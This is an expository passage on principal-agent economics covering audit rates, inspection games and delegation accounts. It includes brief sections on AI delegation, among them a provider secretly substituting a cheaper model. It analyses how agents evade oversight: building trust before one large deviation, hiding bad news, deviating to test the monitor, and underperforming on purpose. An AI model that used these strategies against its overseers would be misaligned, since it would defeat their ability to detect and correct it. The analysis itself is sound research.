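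In the earlier calculations, patience made an agent easier to deter, but here it makes the agent's type harder to discover. Both happen because a patient agent will do more to keep its authority. Whether this is bad for the principal depends on what the agent has to do to look good. An agent that could inflate its count of correct invoices would be like the startup. But a clerk who can look careful only by taking care gives the firm the careful work it asked for, even though the firm never finds out whether the clerk is conscientious or just afraid of dismissal.

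### What happens without these assumptions

The principal in this model cannot commit itself in advance, so it uses whatever it learns against the agent at the first opportunity. An agent would have less reason to boost its results if it knew it would keep its position for some time regardless of them. Ekmekci and colleagues therefore suggest that a deadline or a grace period might help the principal learn more. They also suggest tying pay or investment to performance, or imposing heavy fines for boosting. They leave open what the best contract would be.

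The bad agent must also be able to imitate the good one and find it worthwhile to do so. Otherwise it doesn't react to the test, and the principal can treat its performance as ordinary statistical evidence. A more precise measure then always helps, and delay only postpones the dismissal of bad agents. One such agent is the incapable clerk who can never decide more than 80% of invoices correctly. An impatient agent is equally easy to judge. With the other values in the example unchanged, a bad agent never boosts if it values the next unit of time at less than about 23% of the present one.

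A good agent in the model performs well automatically. Ekmekci and colleagues note that if it could also choose its performance, at no cost, their equilibrium would still exist but would no longer be the only one. In another equilibrium, neither type of agent performs well and the principal ignores the record, so neither type has a reason to change.

### Saving up trust for one large deviation

An agent can also imitate a trustworthy one by doing good work until it is trusted with something valuable. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting their reputation.

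Suppose the firm notices every deviation at once and permanently withdraws authority in response. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, authority worth 1 per round has a future value of 19. Even an agent that cares only about its own gain will handle ordinary invoices carefully, because carelessness saves it just 0.5. Then a large invoice arrives, and the supplier offers the agent a bribe worth 30 to approve a fraudulent payment. The agent accepts, because 30 is more than the 19 it will lose.

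If self-interested and honest agents handle the first 200 invoices in the same way, the firm can't use their records to tell them apart. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, so a firm that initially thought 5% of agents were self-interested should still put the chance at 5% after 200 perfect decisions. If a self-interested agent would approve a fraudulent payment that costs the firm 5,000 on a later invoice, letting the agent decide that invoice costs the firm 250 on average. The firm should have a manager decide that invoice if doing so costs less than 250, however good the agent's record is.

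The agent may even behave better as the opportunity approaches. If it knows that the large invoice will arrive in ten rounds, the value of its authority rises from 20 to 26.6, so it has more reason to avoid losing that authority before then.

Starting agents on small tasks helps only against impatient ones. If each deviation during a trial brings a gain of 2, an agent with a discount factor below 2/3 will deviate and lose its authority while the stakes are small. A patient opportunist will pass the trial. The firm could deter the agent from taking the bribe by raising the value of authority from 1 to about 1.6 per round, but it would have to provide this increase in every round to prevent a single deviation.

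Withdrawing authority after the payment prevents the agent from doing the same again but doesn't recover the 5,000. If a single act can cause irreversible harm, the principal has to rely on measures that work before the act takes effect, such as a limit on the sums the agent can approve or a second signature above that limit.

### Hiding bad news

The agent may also have removed part of the record. In *A dynamic model of censorship*, Sun (2024) studies an evaluator who wants to keep competent agents and dismiss incompetent ones. Only a competent agent can produce a success, which everybody sees and which permanently secures the agent's position. Bad news, such as a complaint, reaches the agent first, and the agent can pay to hide it. Incompetent agents receive more bad news than competent ones.

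If only incompetent agents receive bad news, one piece of it proves that an agent is incompetent. The agent then hides bad news whenever losing its position would be worse for it than hiding the news. Since the evaluator knows this, an absence of bad news is no longer reassuring.

Suppose a competent agent has on average one success per unit of time, an incompetent agent receives 0.8 pieces of bad news, and the evaluator is 50% sure that the agent is competent. If agents can't hide anything, the evaluator's confidence falls during a quiet period at only 5 percentage points per unit of time, because the lack of bad news partly makes up for the lack of successes. If incompetent agents hide all their bad news, confidence falls at 25 percentage points per unit of time. The evaluator then has less information, and competent agents, who have nothing to hide, lose their positions sooner. Incompetent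 agents may also be worse off, because they cannot credibly promise not to hide bad news.

The result can be quite different if competent agents also receive bad news sometimes. Suppose they receive 0.2 pieces per unit of time. If nobody hides anything, one piece of bad news reduces the evaluator's confidence that an agent is competent from 50% to 20%. A competent agent has more reason to hide it than an incompetent one, because a later success is likely to secure its position and it expects to have less bad news to hide in the meantime. Competent agents with reputations in a middle range therefore hide their bad news, while incompetent ones in that range don't.

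Any bad news the evaluator sees in this range must come from an incompetent agent, so it is stronger evidence than it would have been without hiding. Confidence also falls more slowly during a quiet period, at 5 points per unit of time instead of 10. Sun shows that the evaluator and both types of agent may be better off as a result.

This benefit depends on competent agents being willing to do more than incompetent ones to hide evidence, and on nobody being able to fake a success. A principal that can protect only part of the record from tampering should first protect evidence that would prove a deviation outright. The invoice firm, for example, should protect a bank statement showing a payment to the agent before a supplier's vague complaint.

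### Results that are too good

An agent that can't improve its average performance may still be able to make its results more variable. *Too Good to Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2023) shows that a principal may then have to distrust very good results as well as bad ones.

Suppose that competent fund managers earn an average return of 10% a year and incompetent ones 0%. Half of all managers, including potential replacements, are competent. Luck gives each manager's return a standard deviation of at least 5 percentage points, and a manager can increase this by taking risks that the investor doesn't see. If nobody took extra risks, the investor would keep every manager who earned more than 5%. Competent managers would usually be kept, while incompetent ones would have only a 16% chance of being kept.

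The incompetent manager therefore gambles. In the equilibrium for these values, it raises the standard deviation of its returns to about 11 points, while the competent manager stays at 5. The investor responds by keeping only managers whose return is between 3.5% and 21.6%. Above that range, a return is more likely to come from an incompetent manager that gambled than from a competent one. A return of 30%, for example, is about 36 times as likely from the incompetent manager. Despite the upper limit, gambling raises the incompetent manager's chance of being kept to about 35%.

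A simple minimum standard is still the right rule in some cases. Espinosa and Ray give the example of an agent that is 75% likely to be good and that the principal would replace only if that probability fell below 50%. With its good reputation, this agent has less need to take risks. The principal then also needs an upper limit only if agents can keep the standard deviation below about two-thirds of the difference between the two types' averages.

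If the principal can see how much risk the agent takes, an incompetent agent has to take the same risk as a competent one or reveal its incompetence. The principal can then go back to judging results by a minimum standard. An investor therefore has reason to examine a manager's holdings as well as the returns. An upper limit on results also works only if the agent can't discard part of a good result. A manager who could earn 30% and report 20% would evade any limit between the two.

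### Avoiding risk and underperforming on purpose

An agent that expects to lose its position has reason to gamble, while one that is safe for the moment has reason to avoid risk. In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, Aghion and Jackson (2016) ask how a principal can get agents to take worthwhile risks when the outcome will reveal how competent they are and dismissal is the only incentive.

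Suppose a firm thinks its manager is 60% likely to be competent and would replace any manager below 50%. A project succeeds 70% of the time under a competent manager and 40% under an incompetent one. Success earns the firm 100 and failure costs it 50, so the project is worth 37 on average. If it fails, the probability that the manager is competent falls to 43%, and the firm replaces the manager. The manager, who doesn't know its own ability either, faces a 42% chance of dismissal if it accepts the project and none if it declines. It declines, so the firm loses a good project and learns nothing about the manager's competence.

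If the firm could see that the project was worthwhile, it could simply dismiss any manager who declined it, as Aghion and Jackson point out. Otherwise, Aghion and Jackson find that the best rules take one of two forms, provided the principal can commit to them:

- After a period of probation, the principal grants the agent permanent tenure. The agent can then accept risky projects without fear, but the principal has to keep it even if a failure suggests that it is incompetent.
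- The principal dismisses agents that perform badly and also replaces, at random, some of those that choose actions revealing nothing about their competence. In the example, replacing slightly more than 42% of the managers who decline would make accepting the project the safer choice.

Both rules require the principal to act against its own judgement later. The firm would rather keep a manager who has declined, and is 60% likely to be competent, than hire a newcomer who is 50% likely to be. It would also rather break its promise to a tenured manager who has failed. Aghion and Jackson find that a principal that can't commit may do even worse than one that replaces the leader in every period.

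Term limits can help, because an agent in its last term has no later term to lose by taking a risk. Dutta and Yanni (2017), in *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, find that a limit of two periods considerably improves the outcome for a principal that can't commit. In the invoice example, a known end date made things worse, because only the fear of losing authority had kept that agent from saving effort.

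An agent may even want to look less able than it is. *Learning, belief manipulation and optimal relationship termination* (Gao and Xu, 2020) studies an agent whose ability neither side knows at first. Less able agents succeed less often, so the principal has to pay them more for each success. If working hard costs the agent 0.5 and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, a bonus of 1 makes it worthwhile. If it raises the chance by only 25 points, the bonus has to be 2. An agent can therefore shirk, fail and hope that the principal will raise the bonus.

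The principal can discourage agents from hiding their ability by combining pay with the threat of ending the relationship. Gao and Xu find that the principal uses this threat only when it rates the agent's ability above a certain level, since the threat is meant to stop agents with good prospects from hiding their ability. A principal that wanted only to select able agents would instead dismiss those it rated lowest.

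### Where the rule works as intended

A simple rule can also deter poor conduct and select better agents at the same time. Banks and Sundaram, in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, study a long-lived principal that employs a series of agents who differ in type and choose their own actions. The principal can influence them only through its rule for keeping them, and it cannot commit to that rule in advance. Under fairly general conditions, there are equilibria in which the principal keeps an agent only if the agent's output exceeds a threshold, and better types take better actions. High output is then evidence of a good type, so the principal still wants to apply the rule after the work is done.

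In Banks and Sundaram's model, an agent that works harder produces more of what the principal wants, so the principal gains even if the agent does it only to keep its position. The bad startup, by contrast, spends money on figures that are worth nothing to the investor.

The invoice firm is in a similar situation if it checks the decisions itself, no single invoice is worth more to the clerk than the clerk's authority, and the clerk can't refuse difficult cases. Under these conditions, an incapable clerk can't imitate a capable one, and a capable clerk can build a good record only by taking care. A clerk who could choose which invoices to handle might leave the difficult ones to colleagues, much as the manager declines good projects.

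### Whether control reduces voluntary effort

The agents in these models take care only because they have something to gain or lose. Some real agents would take care anyway, and control might make them less willing to do so. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports a laboratory test of this. An agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Beforehand, the principal could leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the session. Agents stated how many points they would give with and without the minimum.

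Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Purely selfish agents would give more, because they would give nothing if free to choose, so a principal facing only such agents should always impose the minimum. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from 25.1 points to 12.2, and with a minimum of 10 it fell from 23.0 to 17.5. A minimum of 20 made little difference to the average, because the points it forced from selfish agents roughly made up for the loss of goodwill from the others.

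Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the sessions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in total. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but this loss usually didn't outweigh the principal's gain from the minimum. The finding that many agents give less under control therefore seems more reliable than the original conclusion that principals often do better without control.

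The minimum was also set in advance rather than in response to the agent's record, and the experiment had no later rounds in which the agent could lose authority. The experiment shows that open distrust can reduce voluntary effort, but it does not measure how much a threat of withdrawal would reduce it.

The reason for the control may also matter. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that control reduced agents' goodwill less when the principal did not aim it at one particular agent, or when it protected something the agent owned. A firm that applies the same withdrawal rule to all its clerks would then lose less goodwill than one that applies it only to a clerk it distrusts.

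## Withdrawal when checking outcomes is costly

So far the firm has learned for free whether each decision was right, but often it would have to pay somebody to find out. An audit is a check that costs money and shows, with some probability, whether the agent deviated in a given round. For example, a second clerk might go through an invoice's file to see which checks the agent skipped. This kind of audit can detect carelessness itself, so a careful agent that was unlucky passes it.

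### How many rounds to audit

Suppose the firm audits a share a of rounds, which it picks at random after the agent has decided, and permanently withdraws authority if it finds a deviation. An audit catches a deviation with probability d and never condemns an agent that complied. In the deterrence condition, the chance of withdrawal is then a × d after a deviation and zero after compliance, so the agent complies when:

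a × d ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δv)

As before, g is what the agent gains from a deviation, v is what authority is worth to it per round, and δ is its discount factor. In the invoice example, with g = 0.5, v = 1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.026. If audits never miss carelessness, the firm needs to audit only 2.6% of rounds, or about one invoice in 38. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change from the basic example | Share of rounds the firm must audit |
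|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| More patient agent (δ = 0.99) | 0.5% |
| Less patient agent (δ = 0.9) | 5.6% |
| Very impatient agent (δ = 0.5) | 50% |
| Gain from a deviation doubles to 1 | 5.3% |
| Gain from a deviation rises to 5 | 26% |
| Audits catch half of all deviations | 5.3% |
| Audits catch a tenth of all deviations | 26% |

If a deviation brought the agent 5 and audits caught only a tenth of deviations, even auditing every round would not deter it.

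Auditing is worthwhile if it costs less than the carelessness it prevents. If carelessness costs the firm 5 per round, as before, auditing 2.6% of rounds is worthwhile at up to 190 per audit. Audits also avoid most of the mistaken withdrawals that come from judging the agent by wrong decisions alone. Even if one in ten audited careful decisions failed the audit, the firm would have to audit only 3.1% of rounds, and a careful agent's authority would still be worth 18.9 out of a possible 20.

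### The temptation to stop auditing

If the threat of withdrawal makes the agent careful, every audit finds a careful agent. The firm would then do better to announce audits and secretly skip them, because it is paying for audits after the agent has already decided how much care to take. But an agent that expects the firm to skip them will stop taking care, which makes audits worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. If the firm cannot commit to an audit rate, then in the only equilibrium the agent is careless just often enough for audits to break even on average, and the firm audits just often enough to make the agent indifferent between care and carelessness.

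Suppose an audit costs 10 and exposing a careless decision is worth 50 to the firm. The firm breaks even on an audit if the agent is careless in 20% of rounds. It would stop auditing if the agent were careless less often, and audit every round if the agent were careless more often. The firm's audit rate has to be the same 2.6% as before, since at that rate the agent gains nothing by changing its conduct.

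Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the cost of an audit doubles to 20, the agent becomes careless in 40% of rounds, but the audit rate stays at 2.6%. If the agent's gain from carelessness doubles, the audit rate rises to 5.3%, but the agent is still careless in 20% of rounds. A firm that sees more carelessness after its auditors raise their fees might blame its agents' character, although the agents' own incentives have not changed.

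Because the firm in this example cannot commit to auditing, it loses an average of 1 per round to extra wrong decisions. If it could commit to auditing 2.6% of rounds, its agents would not be careless, and it would spend only 0.26 per round on audits. It would not need to commit if at least a fifth of its agents were careless whatever it did, because audits would then save at least as much as they cost. But as it removed those agents, it would again be tempted to stop auditing.

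### When many users share one agent

The temptation to skip a check grows when other people benefit from it but contribute nothing to it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who decide whether to rely on an AI system's output or verify it, and who adjust their strategy with experience. Users become more cautious after encountering enough errors, but carry on as before if their results are usually good enough. Hila argues that these individually sensible choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma in which everybody relies on unverified output and shared standards of accuracy decline.

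Suppose that checking an answer takes a user 3 minutes, saves them 2 minutes of later trouble on average, and saves colleagues 4 minutes by stopping errors from reaching them. If everybody checked, each person would be 3 minutes better off per answer. But each user saves a minute by not checking, whatever the others do. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy spreads when it does better than the population's average, so checking would gradually die out. This happens whenever the effort of checking exceeds the checker's own benefit, however much it helps everyone else.

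According to Hila, institutional norms and communication between users can prevent this by committing individuals to a standard. In the example, a rule that gave users more than a minute's worth of trouble for skipping a check would be enough. Hila argues from theory and does not establish how common the problem is. The argument also applies beyond AI. If one client exposes a careless accountant, all the accountant's clients can withdraw their business, so each has reason to leave the auditing to the others.

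### Random or scheduled inspections

If each audit covers a single invoice, the agent must not know which one. If it knew the firm would audit every 38th invoice, it would take care with that one and neglect the other 37.

An audit can instead cover every invoice since the last audit. Then, even if the agent knows the date in advance, it can't limit its care to one decision. At δ = 0.95, the firm could deter carelessness with an announced audit every 21 rounds, because an agent that was careless throughout those rounds would gain about 6.6 but lose authority worth 6.8. If the firm instead held these wider audits at random, with a 2.6% chance after each round, it would need only one every 38 rounds on average. The firm's saving from fewer audits is smaller than it looks, because random audits can come early, while the first scheduled one is always 21 rounds away. The two arrangements cost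 almost the same for a firm that discounts the future as much as the agent does, but a more patient firm would prefer random audits.

Records of past conduct are not always available. A restaurant inspector, for example, sees how clean the kitchen is today, which depends only partly on what the staff did last month. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model inspections of this kind in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random times. Effort makes a change more likely to be for the better. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone, and the firm earns more when people believe its quality is high. A firm that fails an inspection loses reputation rather than formal authority, but the timing of inspections raises the same concern.

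The firm makes an effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough. Effort today benefits the firm only if the resulting quality lasts until the inspection, so the firm discounts a distant inspection both for the delay and for the chance that quality will change in the meantime.

For example, suppose a firm known to have high quality earns 1 per year, a full unit of effort costs 0.45, the discount rate is 10% a year, and quality is open to change 0.9 times a year on average. Scheduled inspections then have to happen at least every 8.3 months, while random inspections, with the same chance at every moment, have to happen only once a year on average. Under a schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next is furthest away. The interval has to be short enough to motivate the firm even then, so for the rest of the interval the firm has more incentive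 than it needs. Varas and colleagues find that a constant chance of inspection is the cheapest way to sustain effort, because it keeps the incentive just strong enough all the time.

Scheduled inspections have an advantage when the principal also wants to know the firm's quality for its own sake. A school regulator, for example, may want to help parents choose a school. Just after an inspection, the regulator already knows how good the school is, so a random inspection the following week would tell it very little. It does better to wait until it is less certain.

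When both incentives and information matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a quiet period with no inspections. The principal then inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times. With the values above and a quiet period of three months, it would inspect about 28% of firms immediately and the rest after a further year on average. A longer quiet period requires the principal to inspect a larger share of firms at its end, until at 8.3 months it has to inspect every firm and the policy becomes a fixed schedule. Varas and colleagues find that purely scheduled inspections are best when inspections are cheap enough, while costly effort favours some randomness.

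The quiet period can also depend on the last result. Since 2009, the United Kingdom has inspected schools rated inadequate every two years and those rated outstanding every five. In the model, such a difference makes sense if information is particularly valuable when a school performs badly.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) models a principal who chooses what to monitor for as well as when to monitor. The best monitoring for sustaining effort produces rare bad news at random times, and the principal dismisses the agent as soon as any arrives. The bad news becomes rarer and more precise as the relationship continues, so an established agent is harder to dismiss.

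These results assume that the principal sticks to its inspection plan. Varas and colleagues point out that a law can force it to, as when the FAA requires an aircraft to pass an inspection every 12 months before it may fly. Without such a law, the agents may enforce the plan by making no further effort once the principal skips an inspection. Fixed dates make this simpler, because everyone can see when an inspection is overdue. With random inspections, an agent that hasn't had one for a while can't tell whether that is by chance or because the principal has stopped inspecting. A principal with many agents can solve this problem by promising to inspect a certain share of them in each period, because the agents can count the inspections.

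In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) also find that a fixed schedule can be best when the arrangement depends on continued cooperation. In their model, the agent should try to comply and report any lapse. The principal inspects at regular intervals while the agent reports that it is complying, and suspends inspections while the agent admits that it is not, because inspecting then would only confirm what the principal already knows.

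### Auditing after a first warning sign

A firm that has free evidence about each round can use it to decide what to audit. Suppose it learns at no cost whether a decision turned out wrong, but has to pay to find out whether the agent was careless. Careless decisions are wrong 20% of the time, so if the firm audits 13% of wrong decisions, each careless decision has a 2.6% chance of leading to withdrawal, which is just enough to deter the agent. A careful agent is wrong 10% of the time, so the firm audits only 1.3% of all rounds. It needs half as many audits as before because a careless agent is wrong twice as often as a careful one.

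This works only against deviations that show up in the evidence the firm sees without an audit. If the agent approves an inflated price and the payment looks normal, the firm will never audit the payment. A firm that suspects such deviations should also audit some decisions that seem right.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a user who pays a company for AI-generated text or code. The user can't see which model the company runs, so the company can save money by substituting a cheaper one. After seeing a cheap first signal, such as the length of an answer, the user can pay for a closer assessment by a person or another AI system. The contract specifies which signals lead to the closer assessment and how much the company earns in each case. In tests on question-answering and code-generation data, these contracts did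 better than ones without this flexibility.

A computer can easily find the best contract if the company has only a few models to choose from. If there are many, each way of cheating may be detectable only after certain signals, and the user has to find the cheapest set of signals that covers every way of cheating. Saig and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation in general. The problem becomes manageable if the closer assessment is statistically independent of the first signal for any given model, and the user wants the company to use the most expensive model.

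In one of their examples, inspection uses up the whole benefit of delegating. A good model costs the company 1 to run and earns the user 2, while a bad one costs nothing and earns nothing. The first signal is uninformative, and a closer check costs 1. If the user always checks and pays the company 1 for using the good model, the user is left with nothing.

Random checks would reduce the user's spending on checking. The user could check 1% of the time and promise to pay 100 whenever a check finds the good model. The company would still expect to earn 1, but the user would spend an average of only 0.01 on checking and keep 0.99. Checking 0.1% of the time and promising 1,000 would be better still, and because the user can always improve a contract this way, no contract is the best one. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose two restrictions, each of which restores an equilibrium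 on its own. Either the user cannot commit to a rate of checking, or the payment after a check can never exceed the payment without one. Under the second restriction, random checks wouldn't help in this example. With a 50% chance of a check, for instance, the user would have to pay 2 every time to make cheating unprofitable.

Withdrawal is limited in the same way, because an agent can lose no more than its authority is worth. The firm can therefore reduce its audit rate only by making that authority more valuable. Doubling v would halve the required audit rate.

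### Agents that test the auditor

The audit-rate condition also assumes that the agent knows how good the audits are. In *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020), neither the agent nor the monitor knows whether the monitor can catch deviations. Each unnoticed deviation makes both less confident that the monitor can. The agent therefore deviates partly to learn whether it will be caught.

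Suppose deviating is worth 1 per year to the agent. A capable monitor would catch it once a year on average, and the agent would then lose 20 and any further chance to deviate. An incapable monitor would never catch it. An agent that cared only about the present would deviate if it thought the monitor less than 5% likely to be capable. But if the monitor is incapable, the agent can deviate forever. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year values that at 10, so it would deviate at any probability below about 37%. If its estimate starts at 30% and it deviates for a year without being caught, the estimate falls to 14%, and the agent has even less reason to stop.

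The monitor's ability also declines unless the monitor invests in maintaining it, for instance by keeping up with new accounting methods. In Marinovic and Szydlowski's basic model, the monitor is rewarded only for catching deviations. While the agent's respect for the monitor keeps it from deviating, there is nothing to catch, and the monitor lets its skills decline. Once the agent begins to deviate, the monitor invests in its skills again if the reward is large enough. If it still catches nothing, it eventually concludes that it is probably incapable and gives up. The monitor could have prevented all deviation by maintaining its ability from the start, but it would have earned no reward for doing so.

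Replacing the monitor before it gives up makes testing less attractive, because what the agent learns about one monitor doesn't apply to the next. Marinovic and Szydlowski see this as an argument for term limits for auditors and board members. A monitor that has served a long time without catching anything may also become willing to take bribes. Making the monitor's wage depend strongly enough on its reputation for competence helps too, because the monitor then has reason to stay competent even when no one is deviating.

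A monitor may do better overseeing several agents than overseeing a single agent, as long as it can punish each agent for its own deviations. Each agent would rather let the others risk testing the monitor. If the monitor can punish only the whole group, each agent deviates more because the others bear part of the penalty.

### Whether people respond to audits

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose by it. The employees they studied raised money for charities from telephone call centres and could gain by claiming donations that nobody had promised. Their employer checked by phoning some of the supposed donors. The experiment varied how closely the employer appeared to be checking.

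Many employees cheated more when checking seemed less likely, as the theory predicts, but many others did not respond to the change. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought their employer treated them in general.

Agents who would take care without audits make auditing less valuable, but they do not reduce the audit rate needed to deter the rest. If half of the invoice firm's agents are like this, auditing 2.6% of rounds prevents only half as much carelessness, and the firm should pay at most 95 per audit instead of 190. A firm that does not audit may see little carelessness at first and wrongly conclude that none of its agents would take advantage of the lack of audits.

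Official inspections can also change conduct. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Levine and colleagues (2012), in which injury rates fell 9.4% at companies that the US workplace safety regulator inspected at random, compared with companies it did not inspect. This measures only the effect of undergoing an inspection, because any threat of inspection would also have affected the companies that were not inspected.

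Audits may worsen conduct that they don't cover. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of some students' work. Checking improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties. About 10% of the students stole coins, and checking their work did not affect theft. An invoice firm that audits only accuracy could likewise get more accurate decisions that arrive late.

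## Withdrawal when the principal cannot see what else the agent could have chosen

An audit can show what an agent did, but not always what else it could have done. Suppose a manager funds a weak project and tells head office that nothing better was on offer. Head office can see that the project is weak, but not which proposals the manager turned down. If there was nothing better, the manager did what the firm asked.

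Suppose a project better than the manager's weak favourite is available in 40% of rounds. A faithful manager funds the favourite only in the other 60%, while a purely self-serving one funds it every time. Funding the favourite once is therefore only 1.67 times as likely from the self-serving manager. Funding it ten times in a row is about 165 times as likely, but a manager who knows this can fund a better project just often enough to break up the run. The firm can still limit how often the manager makes self-serving choices by reducing the manager's future discretion each time the favourite is funded.

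### Discretion as an account

Suppose a firm lets a manager decide each round whether to fund that round's only project. 30% of projects are good and earn the firm 10 each, while the rest are weak and lose it 6 each. The manager gains 3 from running a good project and 1 from running a weak one, and only the manager can tell them apart. A manager free to choose would fund every project and lose the firm 1.2 per round on average, so the firm would do better to fund nothing.

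The firm gives the manager an account with an opening balance of 3. Funding a project reduces the balance by 1, whatever the project's quality. The remaining balance then grows by a ninth before the next round, and the manager can't fund anything while the balance is below 1.

| Manager's choices in the first three rounds | Balance afterwards | What the manager can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Funds nothing | 4.12 | Fund up to five projects in a row |
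| Funds only the first project | 2.74 | Fund up to three projects in a row |
| Funds all three projects | 0.40 | Nothing for nine rounds |

The account balance grows at a rate that offsets the discount factor of 0.9, so the manager loses nothing by waiting. A unit of balance is worth 1 to the manager if spent on a weak project, but up to 3 if saved for a good one. The manager therefore has reason to skip weak projects, even though the firm can't recognise them. The account opens with a balance of 3 because a manager who funds only good projects will need, on average, a present value of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.

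A balance of 10 would cover every project forever, because the 9 left after each deduction would grow back to 10. With that balance, the firm has no further discretion to offer, and the manager has no reason to skip any project.

The firm could also replace the nine-round freeze with a lottery. When the balance falls to 0.4, the firm could restore it to 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise close the account permanently, which would leave the average balance unchanged. An account can therefore lead to a temporary freeze, a permanent loss of authority or a permanent grant of it, and economists' models differ in which outcome they predict.

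### Budgets when nobody can check the agent's reports

*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies a planner who can supply one unit of a good in each round. The unit's value to the agent is either high or low, and the cost of supplying it lies between the two. The planner cares about both the agent's benefit and the cost, so it wants to supply only high-value units, but the agent wants every unit. The planner never learns the values, even afterwards, and can't use money, but it can commit to a rule at the start.

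Under the best rule, the agent may claim a certain number of units in a row, "no questions asked". Each claim reduces this entitlement by one. When the agent passes up a unit, the planner adjusts the entitlement by just enough to make the agent willing to pass up a low-value one.

Surprisingly, passing up a project can reduce the manager's entitlement. With the manager's payoffs from the example, it would raise an entitlement of 6 to about 6.19 but reduce an entitlement of 3 to about 2.85. Part of an entitlement's value is the chance that the current project will be good. Once the manager sees that the project is weak, that chance is gone, and a small entitlement doesn't grow enough to make up for the loss. The simple account in the example gives the manager more than this, because it adds full interest to the entitlement of a manager who already prefers good projects.

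Simple accounts work almost perfectly if the agent is very patient, but can be wasteful otherwise. Guo and Hörner cite numerical work by Hauser and Hopenhayn on two parties who exchange favours, which found that a rule giving every favour the same weight, whatever had happened before, could waste up to 30% of the possible gains.

Under Guo and Hörner's rule, the planner supplies only high-value units at first. After a period of random length, the agent either receives every unit forever or never receives another. Their 2020 version, *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, calls this long-run polarisation. In either case, the agent's reports no longer affect the outcome, so the planner can never again use the agent's information.

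### A principal that cannot promise lasting rewards

Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated delegation*, study a similar problem in which the principal cannot commit. In each round of their model, the principal publicly either delegates or freezes, and a freeze gives both sides zero. If the principal delegates, the agent decides whether to start a project, which may be good or bad. The principal wants only good projects started, while the agent would like to start them all.

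The principal rewards restraint by tolerating some bad projects later, but it can't credibly promise to tolerate them indefinitely. In the account example, letting the manager fund anything costs the firm 1.2 per round, while a freeze costs it nothing. At best, the manager would fund only good projects forever after the reward ends, earning the firm 3 per round. If the firm's discount factor is also 0.9, it would honour a promise of 11 rounds of free funding to reach that outcome, but not 12.

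Lipnowski and Ramos show that a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes can achieve any equilibrium outcome that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. The agent inevitably loses autonomy as the relationship continues, partly because the principal can credibly promise only limited rewards. Once the agent's balance reaches the most that the principal would honour, further restraint can't raise it, but each project the agent starts still lowers it.

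Lipnowski and Ramos (2018), an earlier version of their paper, rel ​ates this to the life cycle of an organisation, which earns less in total but more per project as it matures. With the example's payoffs, a young division that funds ten projects, six of them good, earns 36, or 3.6 per project. An older division that funds only three projects, all good, earns 30, or 10 per project. A rising return per project may therefore come from tighter control rather than better judgement, and the firm may be missing good projects as a result.

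### How agents earn, lose and keep power

*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) presents a model in which an agent can keep discretion permanently, even without commitment by the principal. The principal has the formal authority to choose a project, but only the agent knows which projects are available. The agent's favourite project is always available, while the principal's is available only sometimes. There is also a default project, worth nothing to either side.

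For example, suppose each side gains 2 from its own favourite project and 1 from the other side's, and the principal's favourite is available in 40% of rounds. At first, the agent recommends the principal's favourite whenever it can and its own favourite otherwise, and the principal accepts. The principal earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 per round.

The principal keeps the agent honest by changing the payoff it can expect in the future. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent expects an average payoff of 1.5 per round. Choosing the principal's favourite option raises this to 1.56, while choosing its own reduces it to 1.44. If the agent chooses the principal's favourite six times in a row, its expected payoff exceeds 1.9, and the principal draws lots on whether to grant it full discretion. If it chooses its own favourite seven times in a row, its expected payoff falls below 1, and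 the principal draws lots on whether to restrict the agent.

Li and colleagues prove that the opening phase always ends, and that whatever follows is permanent:

- With full discretion, the agent always chooses its own favourite. In the example, the principal then earns 1 per round.
- With restricted discretion, the agent may choose only the principal's favourite, and both sides otherwise settle for the default project. The principal then earns 0.8 per round.
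- For some other values, the principal may also stop listening to the agent altogether and always choose the default project, which earns it nothing.

In an earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), Li and colleagues explain why the principal should make rewards and punishments permanent but delay them for as long as possible. Both harm the principal, because either way it stops using the agent's information well. But the principal loses nothing by canceling a punishment it has threatened but not yet carried out, and the prospect of cancellation motivates the agent just as well. Once the principal has carried out either a reward or a punishment, it has no way left to motivate the agent.

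An agent that has served the principal well can therefore become entrenched. It earned its discretion by choosing the principal's favourite projects, but it stops choosing them once that discretion is permanent. Taking the discretion back would break the promise that made the agent cooperate. For the same reason, a firm may be slow to adopt a better project that everyone can see, or may never adopt it, even if it would have done so at the start of the relationship.

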